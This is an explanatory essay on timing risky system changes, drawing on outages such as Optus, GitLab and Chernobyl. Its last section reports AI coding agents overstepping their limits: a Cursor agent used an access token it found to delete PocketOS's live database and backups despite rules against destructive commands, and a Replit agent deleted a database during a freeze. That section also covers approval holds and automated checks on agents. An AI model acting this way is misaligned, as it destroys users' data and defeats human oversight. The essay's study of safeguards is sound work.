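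Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus's board, identified ten mistakes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a blog post about the review, lists them all. At least six came before the night began:

- Some engineers missed the meetings that were meant to assess the effect of the work.
- The plan did not clearly include rerouting the traffic.
- Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that lacked the rerouting step.
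- Three engineers reviewed that procedure and did not notice the gap.
- Staff classified the change as urgent and as having no impact.
- The company's equipment records listed the firewall as low risk.

During the upgrade, an alert went off at Nokia, and its engineers assumed the upgrade had triggered a false alarm. When another went off at Optus, its engineers asked Nokia whether the upgrade explained it, and nobody looked further. The engineers who checked the finished work did not notice that more calls were failing. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so a failure in some regions did not stand out. It also had no automated check that would have caught the failing calls within minutes, according to The Edge Singapore, and its senior teams did not learn of the outage for more than 13 hours. Five customers had reported the problem to Optus's call centres, but staff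 did not pass the warnings on.

The case shows how long a fault can go unnoticed, but not that tiredness was the cause. None of the ten mistakes concerns tiredness, and people made most of them while planning the work. Tired engineers may be quicker to dismiss an alert, but a rested engineer who expects an upgrade to set off alarms might do the same at 10:00. The outage also continued for several hours into the working day, and Optus's daytime staff did not notice it either.

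Surfing Complexity objects that the review blames a lack of discipline even though the engineer followed the approved procedure. The engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution, which cut off the emergency calls. The objection is a good one, because if planners and reviewers could all miss the same gap, telling staff to be more careful is unlikely to prevent the next outage. Starting at 10:00 probably wouldn't have prevented this outage, but an alarm for failed emergency calls in each region would have shortened it at any hour.

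### A fault in the middle of the afternoon

Some faults are obvious at once and still do great harm because so many people depend on the system. At about 15:30 Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the country because of a technical problem, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Richardson (2026) reports in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* that a newly installed router at a remote site had overwhelmed the agency's network. A router is a device that directs traffic between networks. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy said the faulty router had caused the outage during routine maintenance.

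The stop lasted more than four hours, and airlines cancelled or delayed thousands of flights. In the model's terms, people found the fault almost immediately, but the number of users was at its highest and the repair was slow. The same router failure at 02:00, with an equally long repair, would have disrupted far fewer flights. In response, the agency halted installation of new routers.

The two cases suggest different remedies. Part of one company's network carries few emergency calls at any time of day (about 45 an hour during the Optus outage), so finding the fault sooner would have helped far more than choosing a quieter time. Air traffic controllers notice at once when their network fails, so the number of flights and the speed of repair matter most in their case.

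### Releasing in office hours

Amazon avoids the night for most of its releases. AWS (2021), in comments to NIST, the US standards agency, includes an article from 2020 in which one of its engineers, Clare Liguori, describes how the company puts new software into service. An automatic pipeline, a program that carries each change through a fixed series of steps, does most of the work:

1. A colleague reviews the code, and the pipeline tests it on systems that customers don't use.
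2. The pipeline installs it on a single machine, which typically handles at most a tenth of the requests in its part of the system.
3. It waits at least an hour. If errors or delays pass a set limit, it rolls the change back without waiting for a person.
4. It then replaces the old version on up to a third of the machines in that area at a time.
5. It repeats these steps around the world, starting in a region with little traffic and moving next to a busy one, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code.

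The pipeline waits at least 12 hours after deploying to the first region, and a typical release takes four or five business days to reach every region. Amazon also makes some of these waits depend on activity. For instance, the pipeline may not continue until the service has received 100 requests of a certain type, so a night with little traffic does not count as a successful test.

Amazon's teams don't start software releases at night, on weekends or on office holidays, and many also exclude Fridays and late afternoons. Nobody watches most releases, so the alertness of the person who wrote the change hardly matters during the release. Amazon chooses the hours to suit whoever has to make repairs if the automatic rollback isn't enough. At night, the on-call engineer takes longer to respond and the rest of the team is asleep.

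With a gradual release, a company can expose few users to a fault without working at night. If the invented shop sends a tenth of its daytime traffic to the new version, it puts 10,000 users an hour at risk, the same number as changing the whole system at 02:00. A fault lasting half an hour would cause 5,000 user-hours of disruption, and a rested team would be at work to fix it.

Gradual release also protects backup machines. Brooker gives the example of a machine that is out of action for one month a year, and so available about 92% of the time. Two such machines, either of which can do the job alone, are available 99.3% of the time if they fail independently. If one bad release stops both at once, availability falls back to 92%. AWS therefore has a rule against changing more than one availability zone (a separate group of data centres) in a region at the same time, according to its *Implement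 change*.

Netflix goes further and deliberately causes failures during office hours. Its engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live system. Some server will eventually fail at 03:00 anyway, so the engineers prefer to be at their desks when they find out whether the rest of the system can cope. This works because Netflix has many interchangeable servers and can easily replace one. A similar test on the only copy of a customer database would be reckless.

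These practices have limits. The evidence for them is an experienced company's reasoning, since Liguori's article gives no figures on faults before and after Amazon adopted its rules. Rollback can't repair damaged data. Gradual release needs someone or something to watch for trouble. Optus upgraded its firewalls one at a time, but this did not help because nobody noticed that the sixteenth had failed.

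Small companies can copy part of the method. They can install new software with the new feature switched off, then turn it on for a few customers on a weekday morning. If something goes wrong, they can turn it off again without rolling back the software.

### Software bugs by hour of the day

The best evidence on whether programmers make more mistakes at night comes from open-source projects, which record the time of every change. *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?* (Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, 2011) studied the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which had 222,332 commits (saved units of work), and PostgreSQL, a database program, which had 31,098.

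The researchers searched for commits whose descriptions contained the word "fix". They traced the lines each fix changed back to the commit that introduced them, and counted that earlier commit as buggy. By this measure, about a quarter of all commits were buggy. Commits made between midnight and 04:00 in the programmer's local time were buggier than average, and those made between 07:00 and noon were less buggy.

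The method is rough, because some fixes update code that was correct when written. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that 86% to 87% of the fixes they had identified were real and that they had missed more than a quarter of the real ones. These errors probably affect all hours about equally, so they are unlikely to have created the pattern.

Tiredness is a plausible explanation, but Eyolfson and colleagues stress that they found only a correlation. Programmers who commit at 02:00 may be rushing to meet a deadline or working after a day at another job. Newer contributors to Linux also did more of their work between midnight and 02:00, and 30% of their commits were buggy, compared with 21% for people with at least two years on the project. Inexperience doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because late-night commits were buggier in both groups.

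The timing also doesn't match the circadian low well. Linux commits were clearly buggier than average from midnight to 03:00. The rate between 03:00 and 04:00 was not reliably different from the average, and commits after 04:00 tended to be less buggy. If the body clock were the main cause, the worst hours should come later in the night. The accident curves that Folkard and colleagues fitted also peaked around midnight. One possible reason is that most people working at 01:00 have stayed up late, while some of those working at 05:30 have just had a night's sleep.

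A later version of the study, *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics* by Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, added a third project, the Xorg display server, with 10,835 commits. The researchers also corrected for the number of hours of the day they tested, and the late-night result held.

The time of a commit shows when a programmer finished a piece of work, which may have taken days and may not be released to customers until months later. The findings therefore apply better to writing a change than to running one that others have already tested. They support preparing and reviewing the commands for a 02:00 change during the day, so that the engineer has nothing to write at night. The Optus plan shows that daytime preparation can still go badly wrong.

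### The dispute over Friday releases

Software teams argue about whether to release on Fridays. Opponents say that a fault may take hours to appear, so a Friday release can ruin the weekend of whoever has to fix it. Repairs also take longer when colleagues are away, and a fault may wake the customers' engineers on a Friday night. Supporters argue that a team afraid of Friday releases should fix the underlying problem, such as weak tests or poor monitoring. Brooker thinks both positions are reasonable.

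The data on bugs don't support the idea that programmers do worse work on Fridays. Śliwerski and colleagues found that Friday commits were the buggiest in Eclipse and Mozilla, but a later study by Eyolfson and colleagues found small differences between days that varied from project to project. In Linux, Monday's commits were the buggiest and Sunday's the least buggy, while in PostgreSQL, Sunday's were noticeably buggier than the rest. These studies measured how often programmers introduce faults, but the argument against Friday releases is mainly about how long faults last.

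When a team doesn't release on Fridays, finished changes pile up. Releasing ten together on Monday makes a fault more likely than releasing one, and the team then has to work out which of the ten caused it. Amazon tries to keep the periods when it blocks releases short enough to avoid this.

The case against Friday releases seems stronger to me for a Friday afternoon than for the whole day.

A Friday release at 10:00 leaves most of a working day to notice and fix a fault, while one at 16:00 leaves an hour. Bad tooling alone probably doesn't explain why teams avoid Friday releases, since many of Amazon's teams avoid them despite having extensive tests and automatic rollback.

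### Security patches and the speed of attackers

A patch is an update that fixes a flaw in a program. When the flaw would let attackers in, waiting for a better hour to install the patch is also risky. That risk was rising in late 2026 because AI tools were making flaws easier to find. Publishing a patch can also alert attackers to the flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that attackers use AI to work out from a patch which flaw it fixes.

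Rushing a change is also risky. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, as saying that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. On 17 November an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to come back up after being patched for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

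Several companies had outages that month, and the government found no sign that they were connected. Experts told reporters that hurried patching was probably a major factor, but the causes of many remain unclear. Hurry can't explain all of them, because Microsoft traced its 11 November outage partly to a defect that had gone unnoticed in a network fix since installation began in the summer.

The waiting rule for surgery also works for patches. Suppose that installing a patch at 18:00 without full testing, rather than at 10:00 the next day, adds two percentage points to the chance of an outage that loses 200,000 user-hours. Waiting then saves 4,000 user-hours on average. If a break-in would do as much harm as losing 2,000,000 user-hours, waiting is better only if the chance of a break-in during those 16 hours is below 0.2%.

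For most flaws, the chance of an attack that night is probably below 0.2%. Josh Bressers, of the security company VulnCheck, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. The chance that attackers will use a given flaw against a particular company on a particular night is usually much smaller. The count leaves out undetected attacks, though, and attackers will start using some newly published flaws later. If attackers are already using the flaw and the company's servers are open to the internet, the chance could easily exceed 0.2%, and the engineers should install the patch that evening.

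For urgent fixes, Amazon follows its usual steps with shorter waits. Very experienced engineers review the fix, and the team holds back other changes and watches the release as it happens. A company that has to patch at 22:00 can do something similar by keeping the patch small, starting with one server and having a second engineer watch the error rates. Staff should also be strict about what counts as urgent, since Optus's upgrade was wrongly labelled urgent.

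### A procedure for choosing the hour

An engineer planning a change can settle most of the timing by working through four questions in order.

1. Does the change have to stop the system? If so, schedule it for the quietest period and give it to people who will be rested then, such as colleagues in another time zone.
2. What would remain damaged after a rollback? If the answer is nothing, a weekday morning is usually best. If the change could damage data, make a copy, practise restoring it, and pick the quietest hour at which a rested team can be present, because every extra user adds records to repair.
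3. How would anyone find out that the change had failed? Name the measurement that would show it and check that an alarm is attached to it. If a fault would appear only under heavy use, release to a small share of users in the daytime, or simulate heavy use on a copy first.
4. Who will be on duty while a fault could still appear? Subtract the time that a fault usually takes to appear, and the time needed to repair it, from the end of the working day. If faults show within three hours and repairs take up to two, a team that goes home at 17:00 should start no later than noon.

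The answers often point to splitting the change. For the shop's order database, the engineer can add the new structure on a Tuesday at 10:00 and keep the old one, with the program writing every order to both. If something goes wrong, the shop can return to the old structure without losing any orders. A week later, after several busy days without trouble, the engineer can back up the old structure and delete it. Only the deletion is hard to undo, and it isn't urgent, so it can wait for a morning when the engineer has slept well.

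## When the planned hour slips or the work cannot wait

A job planned for a weekday morning can end up being done after midnight because another job overran or a fault appeared in the evening. Nobody chose that hour, and the people on duty may not be the ones who prepared for the job.

### Chernobyl, 25 and 26 April 1986

The test that ended in the Chernobyl disaster was planned for the afternoon, during a maintenance shutdown of reactor 4. Staff wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the backup diesel generators took over. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an international group of nuclear safety advisers, reprints two Soviet investigations that give the times.

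Operators began lowering the power at 01:06 on 25 April and had reached half power before 04:00. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required, and the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to postpone the test. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the reason was a delay in starting up another power plant. Operators resumed lowering the power at 23:10, and a new shift took over at midnight. Managers had briefed the day shift on the test. Under the original plan, the night shift would only have had to keep a shut-down reactor cool.

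The plan called for a test at 700 megawatts of heat. At 00:28, with the power at about 500, operators switched from one automatic control system to another and the power fell to 30, for reasons that remain disputed. To raise it again, they withdrew nearly all the control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. They reached only 200 megawatts and began the test at that level at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the reactor was out of control. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the explosion killed two workers that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks.

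The delay put a less prepared crew in charge, but its effect on the reactor is less clear. A reactor running at reduced power builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and makes it harder to raise the power again. The IAEA attributes the crew's failure to reach 700 megawatts to the hours at half power and the later power drop. The operators' reserve of control, measured in equivalent control rods in the core, was 13.2 rods at 07:10 on 25 April, 26 at 23:10 and about 8 just before the test. The rules required a shutdown at 15. On these figures, the reactor partly recovered during the wait, and the power drop after midnight did more to reduce the reserve than the nine hours before it. The 13.2 figure is uncertain, though, because staff had found the computer's calculation unreliable that morning.

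Macleod (2016), in *Chernobyl*, argues that the test might have passed without incident if it had stayed with the day shift. This is plausible because a briefed crew might have called off the test when the power fell. One of the Soviet investigations says that the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, but that nobody had yet done the studies to check this. The accident, at 01:23, came slightly before the circadian low, and the IAEA does not list tiredness among the causes. Its strongest criticism of the crew is that they "did not stop and think" when they missed the planned power, and changed the test on the spot.

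The reactor had serious faults that would have been just as dangerous at 14:00. Boiling in the core could raise the power, which caused more boiling. The control rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, and their graphite sections could briefly raise the power in the lower part of the core when operators inserted them from the top. Engineers had seen this rise at another plant in 1983, but the designers had not corrected the fault, and the Chernobyl operators did not know how dangerous it was. The control room had no display of the reserve of control, and no rule barred operators from running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The same Soviet investigation concluded that similar conditions could have arisen in ordinary operation without any mistake by the staff. Running the test on time might have prevented this accident, but other reactors of the same design would have remained just as dangerous.

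### GitLab, 31 January 2017

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss their code. It kept its data on a main database server, which a standby server continuously copied. GitLab (2017) published a first account the day after its January 31 database outage, and *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) nine days after that.

That evening, spam and a mistaken attempt to remove an employee's account overloaded the main server. The standby fell so far behind that copying stopped. One engineer had been about to finish for the night, at around 23:00 local time, but stayed to fix it.

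To repair the standby, the engineers had to empty its data folder and run a program to copy everything across again. The program seemed to hang. They raised a limit on the main server, which then failed to restart until they lowered another setting, and the program still seemed to hang. It was waiting for the main server to begin the copy, which is normal, but the company's instructions did not explain this and the colleague who knew it was not around. One engineer decided to delete the standby's folder again and ran the command on the main server by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained.

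The site was down for about 18 hours. GitLab lost about six hours of changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. None of its five methods of backing up or copying data was working reliably. One had been failing without anyone knowing, because the mail system rejected the warning emails. GitLab would have lost almost a full day of changes if the same engineer had not happened to copy the database for other work about six hours earlier.

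InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists fatigue as a cause, but GitLab's own analysis of the causes does not mention it. The engineer typed the right command in the wrong window, the kind of absent-minded slip that aircraft mechanics made most often between 02:00 and 03:00. People also make such slips at 11:00, so this one case cannot show whether fatigue was to blame. The late hour probably did more harm by making the colleague who knew the program unavailable. GitLab's chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, told the magazine Increment that the engineer was not the person on call, and that nobody was following a written procedure because the problem did not yet count as an outage.

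The repair could probably have waited until morning. Customers were using the main server, so the delay would have meant one night without a standby. That was riskier than the engineers knew, because their backups were not working, but still much less risky than deleting folders by hand late at night. In the middle of the repair, though, they must have thought one more attempt would finish it.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

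Both crews kept going in small steps, and most of those steps probably looked sensible at the time. Few people judge well whether to abandon a job that seems nearly done, so the planner should set the stopping points beforehand. Four rules cover most cases:

1. Set a latest start time. If the work has not begun by then, it does not begin.
2. Set a latest turn-back time. If the work is not finished and checked by then, the crew restores the old state, even if success looks ten minutes away.
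3. Treat a missed slot as a cancelled one. The planner picks a new date with the same care as the first, and nobody moves the job to later the same night.
4. Ask for fresh approval if the crew changes. The incoming leader reads the plan, checks the state of the system and is free to refuse.

At Chernobyl, either the third or the fourth rule could have stopped the test. A latest start time of 16:00 on 25 April would have cancelled it seven hours before the grid controller gave permission to continue. But staff had run similar tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985, so cancelling might have meant waiting a year or more for another shutdown. A manager facing that wait has a strong reason to make an exception, so only someone who does not need the job finished should be able to grant one.

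The rules have drawbacks. Repeated cancellation can delay an important repair for weeks. Turning back is also risky, and the crew does it late and disappointed, so they should practise the rollback as carefully as the change. A strict turn-back time can tempt people to rush, so the planner should base it on the slowest likely run, not the average.

The rule about new dates needs an exception for work with its own deadline, such as an operation on a patient with sepsis. If the deadline comes before the next good slot, the work has to go ahead that night with a crew prepared for it. Surgeons usually cannot undo an operation partway through, so their latest start time has to leave room for the whole operation.

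### A worked timeline

Suppose an online shop has to close while its engineers move the order database to new machines. The shop can close at midnight and must reopen by 06:00, before customers return. In rehearsals, the move took three hours on average and three and a half at worst. Restoring the old database and checking it took an hour and a half. The planner adds a half-hour margin because people work more slowly at that time of night.

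turn-back time = end of the window − time to roll back − margin

latest start = turn-back time − longest likely length of the job

The turn-back time is therefore 04:00, two hours before 06:00. The latest start is three and a half hours earlier, at 00:30. The start can slip by only half an hour, even though the window is six hours long and the job normally takes three.

| Time | What should have happened | If it has not |
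|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Shop closed, copying begins | Wait, but no later than 00:30 |
| 00:30 | Copying under way | Reopen the shop and pick a new date |
| 02:50 | Copying finished | Turn back now |
| 04:00 | New database running and checked | Turn back now |
| 06:00 | Shop open on the new or the old database | Call in the day team early |

The 02:50 checkpoint is based on the slowest rehearsal, in which switching over and checking took 70 minutes after copying finished. If copying is still running at 02:50, the crew will probably miss the 04:00 deadline, and turning back then saves them over an hour of pointless work.

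Suppose that at 04:00 the engineers find a fault and think they can fix it in 20 minutes. They are tired and want to finish, so their estimate may be too short. If they are right, the shop opens on the new database well before 06:00. If they are wrong and give up at 04:30, the rollback ends at 06:00, with no margin. If they give up at 05:15, the shop opens 45 minutes late, and the people carrying out the rollback are in the middle of their circadian low.

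The calculation depends on a measured rollback time. GitLab needed about 18 hours to copy its data back, mainly because the copy was on slow disks. With a rollback that long, a six-hour window has no turn-back time. The planner would then have to restore the data faster, for example by keeping the old machines untouched until the new ones have run for a day, or treat the job as irreversible from its first destructive step. Rollback also takes longer once the shop has reopened and taken orders on the new database.

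### Preparing a crew for the night

Some jobs have to happen at night because the system must stop or the harm is growing. If no colleague in a daytime time zone can do the work, the next best choice is a crew with no other duties. The planner takes them off work the day before so that they can sleep late and nap in the afternoon, when a small dip in alertness after lunch makes it easier to fall asleep. Somebody else takes over in the morning.

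Naps have measurable but modest effects. Smith-Coggins and colleagues (2006), in *Improving Alertness and Performance in Emergency Department Physicians and Nurses*, randomly assigned 49 doctors and nurses on night shifts to a 40-minute nap break at 03:00 or to no nap. The nap group slept for about 25 minutes on average. At 07:30 they had about 3.1 lapses on the reaction-time test, compared with 4.1 in the no-nap group, and they felt less tired. They also tended to insert a drip faster in a simulator (66 seconds against 86), but that difference could have been chance. At 04:00, soon after the nap, they did worse on a memory test than the no-nap group.

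Pilots seem to benefit from naps too. In a NASA study, *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX* (1994), Rosekind and colleagues gave 12 long-haul pilots a planned 40-minute rest in their seats during the quiet part of the flight, while nine others kept working. The resting pilots fell asleep in 93% of the rest periods, for about 26 minutes. Afterwards they were more alert than the others, through descent and landing. Both studies are small and neither measured serious errors, so they support naps as an easy aid but not as a substitute for a night's sleep.

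The crew needs time to recover from sleep inertia before any critical step, and an hour is a sensible gap. In the shop's timeline, one engineer could nap from 00:15 to 00:55 while another watches the copying, which leaves over an hour before the switch at about 02:00. A nap starting at 01:30 would end just as the hardest part began.

Planners can also leave fewer decisions for the night by preparing commands during the day and specifying which readings mean "continue" and which mean "turn back". If a step is not in the plan, work should stop until someone outside the crew has considered it. GitLab's engineers changed two settings on the live server before the deletion, and the first change would have been a good moment to stop. The IAEA similarly recommends that staff halt a nuclear test if the procedure does not work as planned, while they evaluate any change properly.

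A second check belongs just before each step that the crew cannot easily undo. It works best when it confirms a specific fact. Before a deletion, a second engineer can read out the names of the machine and the folder while the first compares them with the plan. Asking "does this look right?" is weaker, as the reviews before the Optus upgrade showed. After its outage, GitLab set out to make the command prompt show more clearly which machine an engineer was using, which helps even when nobody else is awake.

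In an emergency there may be no time for a nap or a rehearsal. An engineer woken by an alarm at 04:00 can still call a second person at once and start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as switching off a faulty feature or sending traffic to another server. Once the harm has stopped growing, deleting and rebuilding can usually wait for the day team.

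## Holding irreversible automated actions until a rested person can review them

The hour at which a program deletes a database matters, even though software doesn't get tired, because people have to approve what the program does, notice its mistakes and repair the damage. Anyone with one of these jobs is an overseer. A program that runs all night may need an overseer during the circadian low, or it may leave a night's worth of decisions for whoever arrives at 09:00.

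AI agents have made this situation common. These are programs that use a language model to act through other software, for example by running commands or sending emails. *Running auto mode in production*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, quotes an engineer who started an agent at 22:00, let it run until 05:00 and had three sets of code changes to review in the morning. Code changes can usually wait for a reviewer. If the agent had been deleting customer records, the engineer might have found out in the morning that they were gone.

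A hold is a rule that stops an automated action until a named person has approved it. If that person must be rested, requests made at night usually wait until morning.

### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On a Friday afternoon, an AI agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

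The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when a login failed to match. It searched other files for an access token, a string that works like a password, and used the one it found to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume contained the live database, and Railway kept the routine backups there too. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

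Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway eventually recovered the full database, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

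Tiredness played no obvious part, since the deletion happened during the day and nobody approved it. The case is more useful for showing that a hold has to be in the system that carries out the action. Crane's project rules and Cursor's standard instructions both prohibited destructive commands, but the agent ran one anyway, and Railway's system carried out the request because it came with a valid token. Another instruction to the agent would probably have failed in the same way. If Railway's system had refused to delete a volume until a person confirmed it through a separate channel, the request would have failed no matter who or what sent it.

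In a similar earlier case reported by Fortune (2025), an agent made by Replit deleted a live database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The system was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, but this evidently did not block the agent's commands.

### How often agents act irreversibly, and how people approve them

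Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Claude classified each call from its context. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 0.8% of all the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

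The 73% figure is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none. The 0.8% could be too high or too low, because Claude could not always distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents make long runs of small edits that are easy to undo. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a much higher share of irreversible actions, because a sent email can't be taken back. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have changed a good deal since.

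Even so, a hold is practical when only about 1% of calls are irreversible. If an agent that would make 2,000 tool calls in a night needed approval for every one, it would stop at the first and wait until morning. If only the irreversible calls wait, the reviewer finds about 16 requests at 09:00. A company running 50 such agents would have 800, too many for one person to read carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its individual permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. This does not prove that people check plans more carefully, because most individual requests are probably harmless and users may reject a plan only because they want a different approach.

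An experiment in the same article is stronger evidence of careless approval. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses another AI model to examine each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

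The testers had no data of their own at stake, so they were probably less careful than an engineer guarding a company's only database. Anthropic also sells the product that includes the automated check. Still, the 17% should concern anyone designing a hold. Early in a session, testers had seen few requests and had little reason to be weary of them, yet five out of six approved a dangerous command. Rest won't help reviewers much if their morning review consists of approving one request after another.

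Experienced users often stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving to monitoring, and argues against rules that require a person to approve every action. That argument is reasonable while the engineer is at work, but nobody is there to interrupt an agent that runs overnight while the engineer sleeps.

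### Building the hold

Suppose the online shop from the earlier examples has an agent that tidies its order database each night. The designers of the hold first list what the agent can do and sort the actions by whether somebody could undo them. They should do this themselves, because agents can misjudge how much their actions will affect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). The agent deleted branches from the shared remote copy, though the user may have wanted to delete only the local ones.

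People can't reliably tell from a command's name whether it can be undone. Deleting a Railway volume through the company's API used to be permanent, but customers who deleted one on the website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases. Reversibility also depends on scale, since staff could rebuild one deleted order from its confirmation email but not 40,000. Designers who can't tell whether an action is reversible should treat it as irreversible.

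An undo period also has to last until somebody is likely to notice the mistake. If an agent deletes a volume at 16:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour period ends at 16:00 on Sunday, 17 hours before staff return at 09:00 on Monday. For a company that closes at weekends, 72 hours would be a sensible minimum.

Reversible actions can run at once, with a log that someone reads the next day. For example, Claude Code's automatic mode allows reading, searching and edits inside the user's project without a check, because programmers can recover earlier versions of the edited files. Commands that could have wider effects go through an automated check. The shop could let its agent label, sort and copy orders all night, and hold only the deletions for review.

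Each held action goes into a queue and needs a deadline and a safe default, which takes effect if nobody answers in time. The default should never be approval, because a queue that nobody reads would then offer no protection. Usually the safe default is to do nothing, but sometimes doing nothing is harmful and the designers have to choose a reversible substitute.

| Request at 02:00 | Latest time for an answer | Default if nobody answers |
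|---|---|---|
| Delete old customer records | End of the next working day | Keep the records |
| Email 5,000 customers about a price change | Noon | Do not send the email |
| Delete files because a disk will be full by 11:00 | 10:00 | Move the files to another disk |
| Close an account that looks fraudulent | 24 hours later | Freeze the account |

The deadline for reviewing a held action depends on how much harm a delay would do, as it does for a patient waiting for surgery. If a disk will fill up at 05:00, before the reviewer arrives, the agent moves the files and a person decides in the morning whether to delete them. Meanwhile, the agent should carry on with jobs that don't depend on the held request. When Claude Code runs with no user present, it shuts down after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, which is safe but can leave the rest of the night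 unused.

### Approvals that go stale

An approval can be out of date by the time the action runs. Suppose an agent asks at 22:00 to delete 1,200 accounts because their owners have placed no orders for three years. Three of those customers place orders overnight, and the reviewer approves the request at 09:10. If the program deletes every account on the 22:00 list, it deletes the accounts of three active customers.

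A new list drawn up at 09:10 could include thousands of customers the reviewer never saw, for example if a fault overnight had wiped the dates from 30,000 recent orders. The program therefore needs both the approved list and the conditions that made the deletion safe, such as "no orders since 2023" and "backup less than a day old". Just before running, it checks the conditions again, removes the three returning customers from the list and deletes the other 1,197. If the backup has failed, it deletes nothing and sends the request back.

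Claude Code does something similar for commands that could discard unsaved work. The automated check first receives the current state of the files, so its decision can reflect what would be lost.

An approval should also cover one action and expire after a short time, perhaps an hour. Anthropic tested an early version of its automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% (about nine). In most of the misses the researchers examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said or approved earlier as consent. People can make the same mistake. A reviewer who approved a deletion on Monday may approve Tuesday's because it looks the same, although it applies to a different table.

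### Who counts as rested

The roster should determine who counts as rested, so that reviewers don't have to judge their own tiredness when they approve an action. Based on the sleep research, a reasonable rule is that the reviewer has had eight hours off call in which to sleep, has been awake for one to about 12 hours, and is outside their circadian low. These thresholds are judgement calls, and a small company may have to relax them.

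If reviewers must be rested, an engineer who got up at 03:00 to repair a server cannot review the held actions at 09:00, and a colleague takes over. The wait is not always long, because a colleague in a time zone where it is daytime can approve a request at 02:00. The roster should name one reviewer and one deputy, because a request sent to a whole team may go unanswered if each member assumes someone else is handling it.

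Reviewers need more than rest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that organisations choose reviewers who know the work and exclude anyone who benefits when the action goes through. At the shop, the manager whose storage budget is overspent should not approve deletions.

### What a tired reviewer misses

Computer scientists have begun to build tiredness into systems that divide work between people and software. In "learning to defer", a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most versions assume that the expert is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replace that assumption with a curve of accuracy against workload. Accuracy rises over the first few cases as the person warms up, and then declines:

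accuracy after n cases = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

The floor is the person's lowest accuracy, m is the number of cases at the middle of the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. In one example setting, over 100 cases, the simulated person starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% after five cases, falls to about 85% after 38 and ends close to 70%. The program adds one to n each time it passes a case to the person. It learns by trial and error how to divide the work, within a limit on how many cases the person may take.

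Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of images and averaged its accuracy over every possible split of the work, from all software to all human. On everyday photographs it scored 74.0, against 71.0 for the best rival. On slides of colon tissue it scored 84.1, against 83.2. The human experts were simulated.

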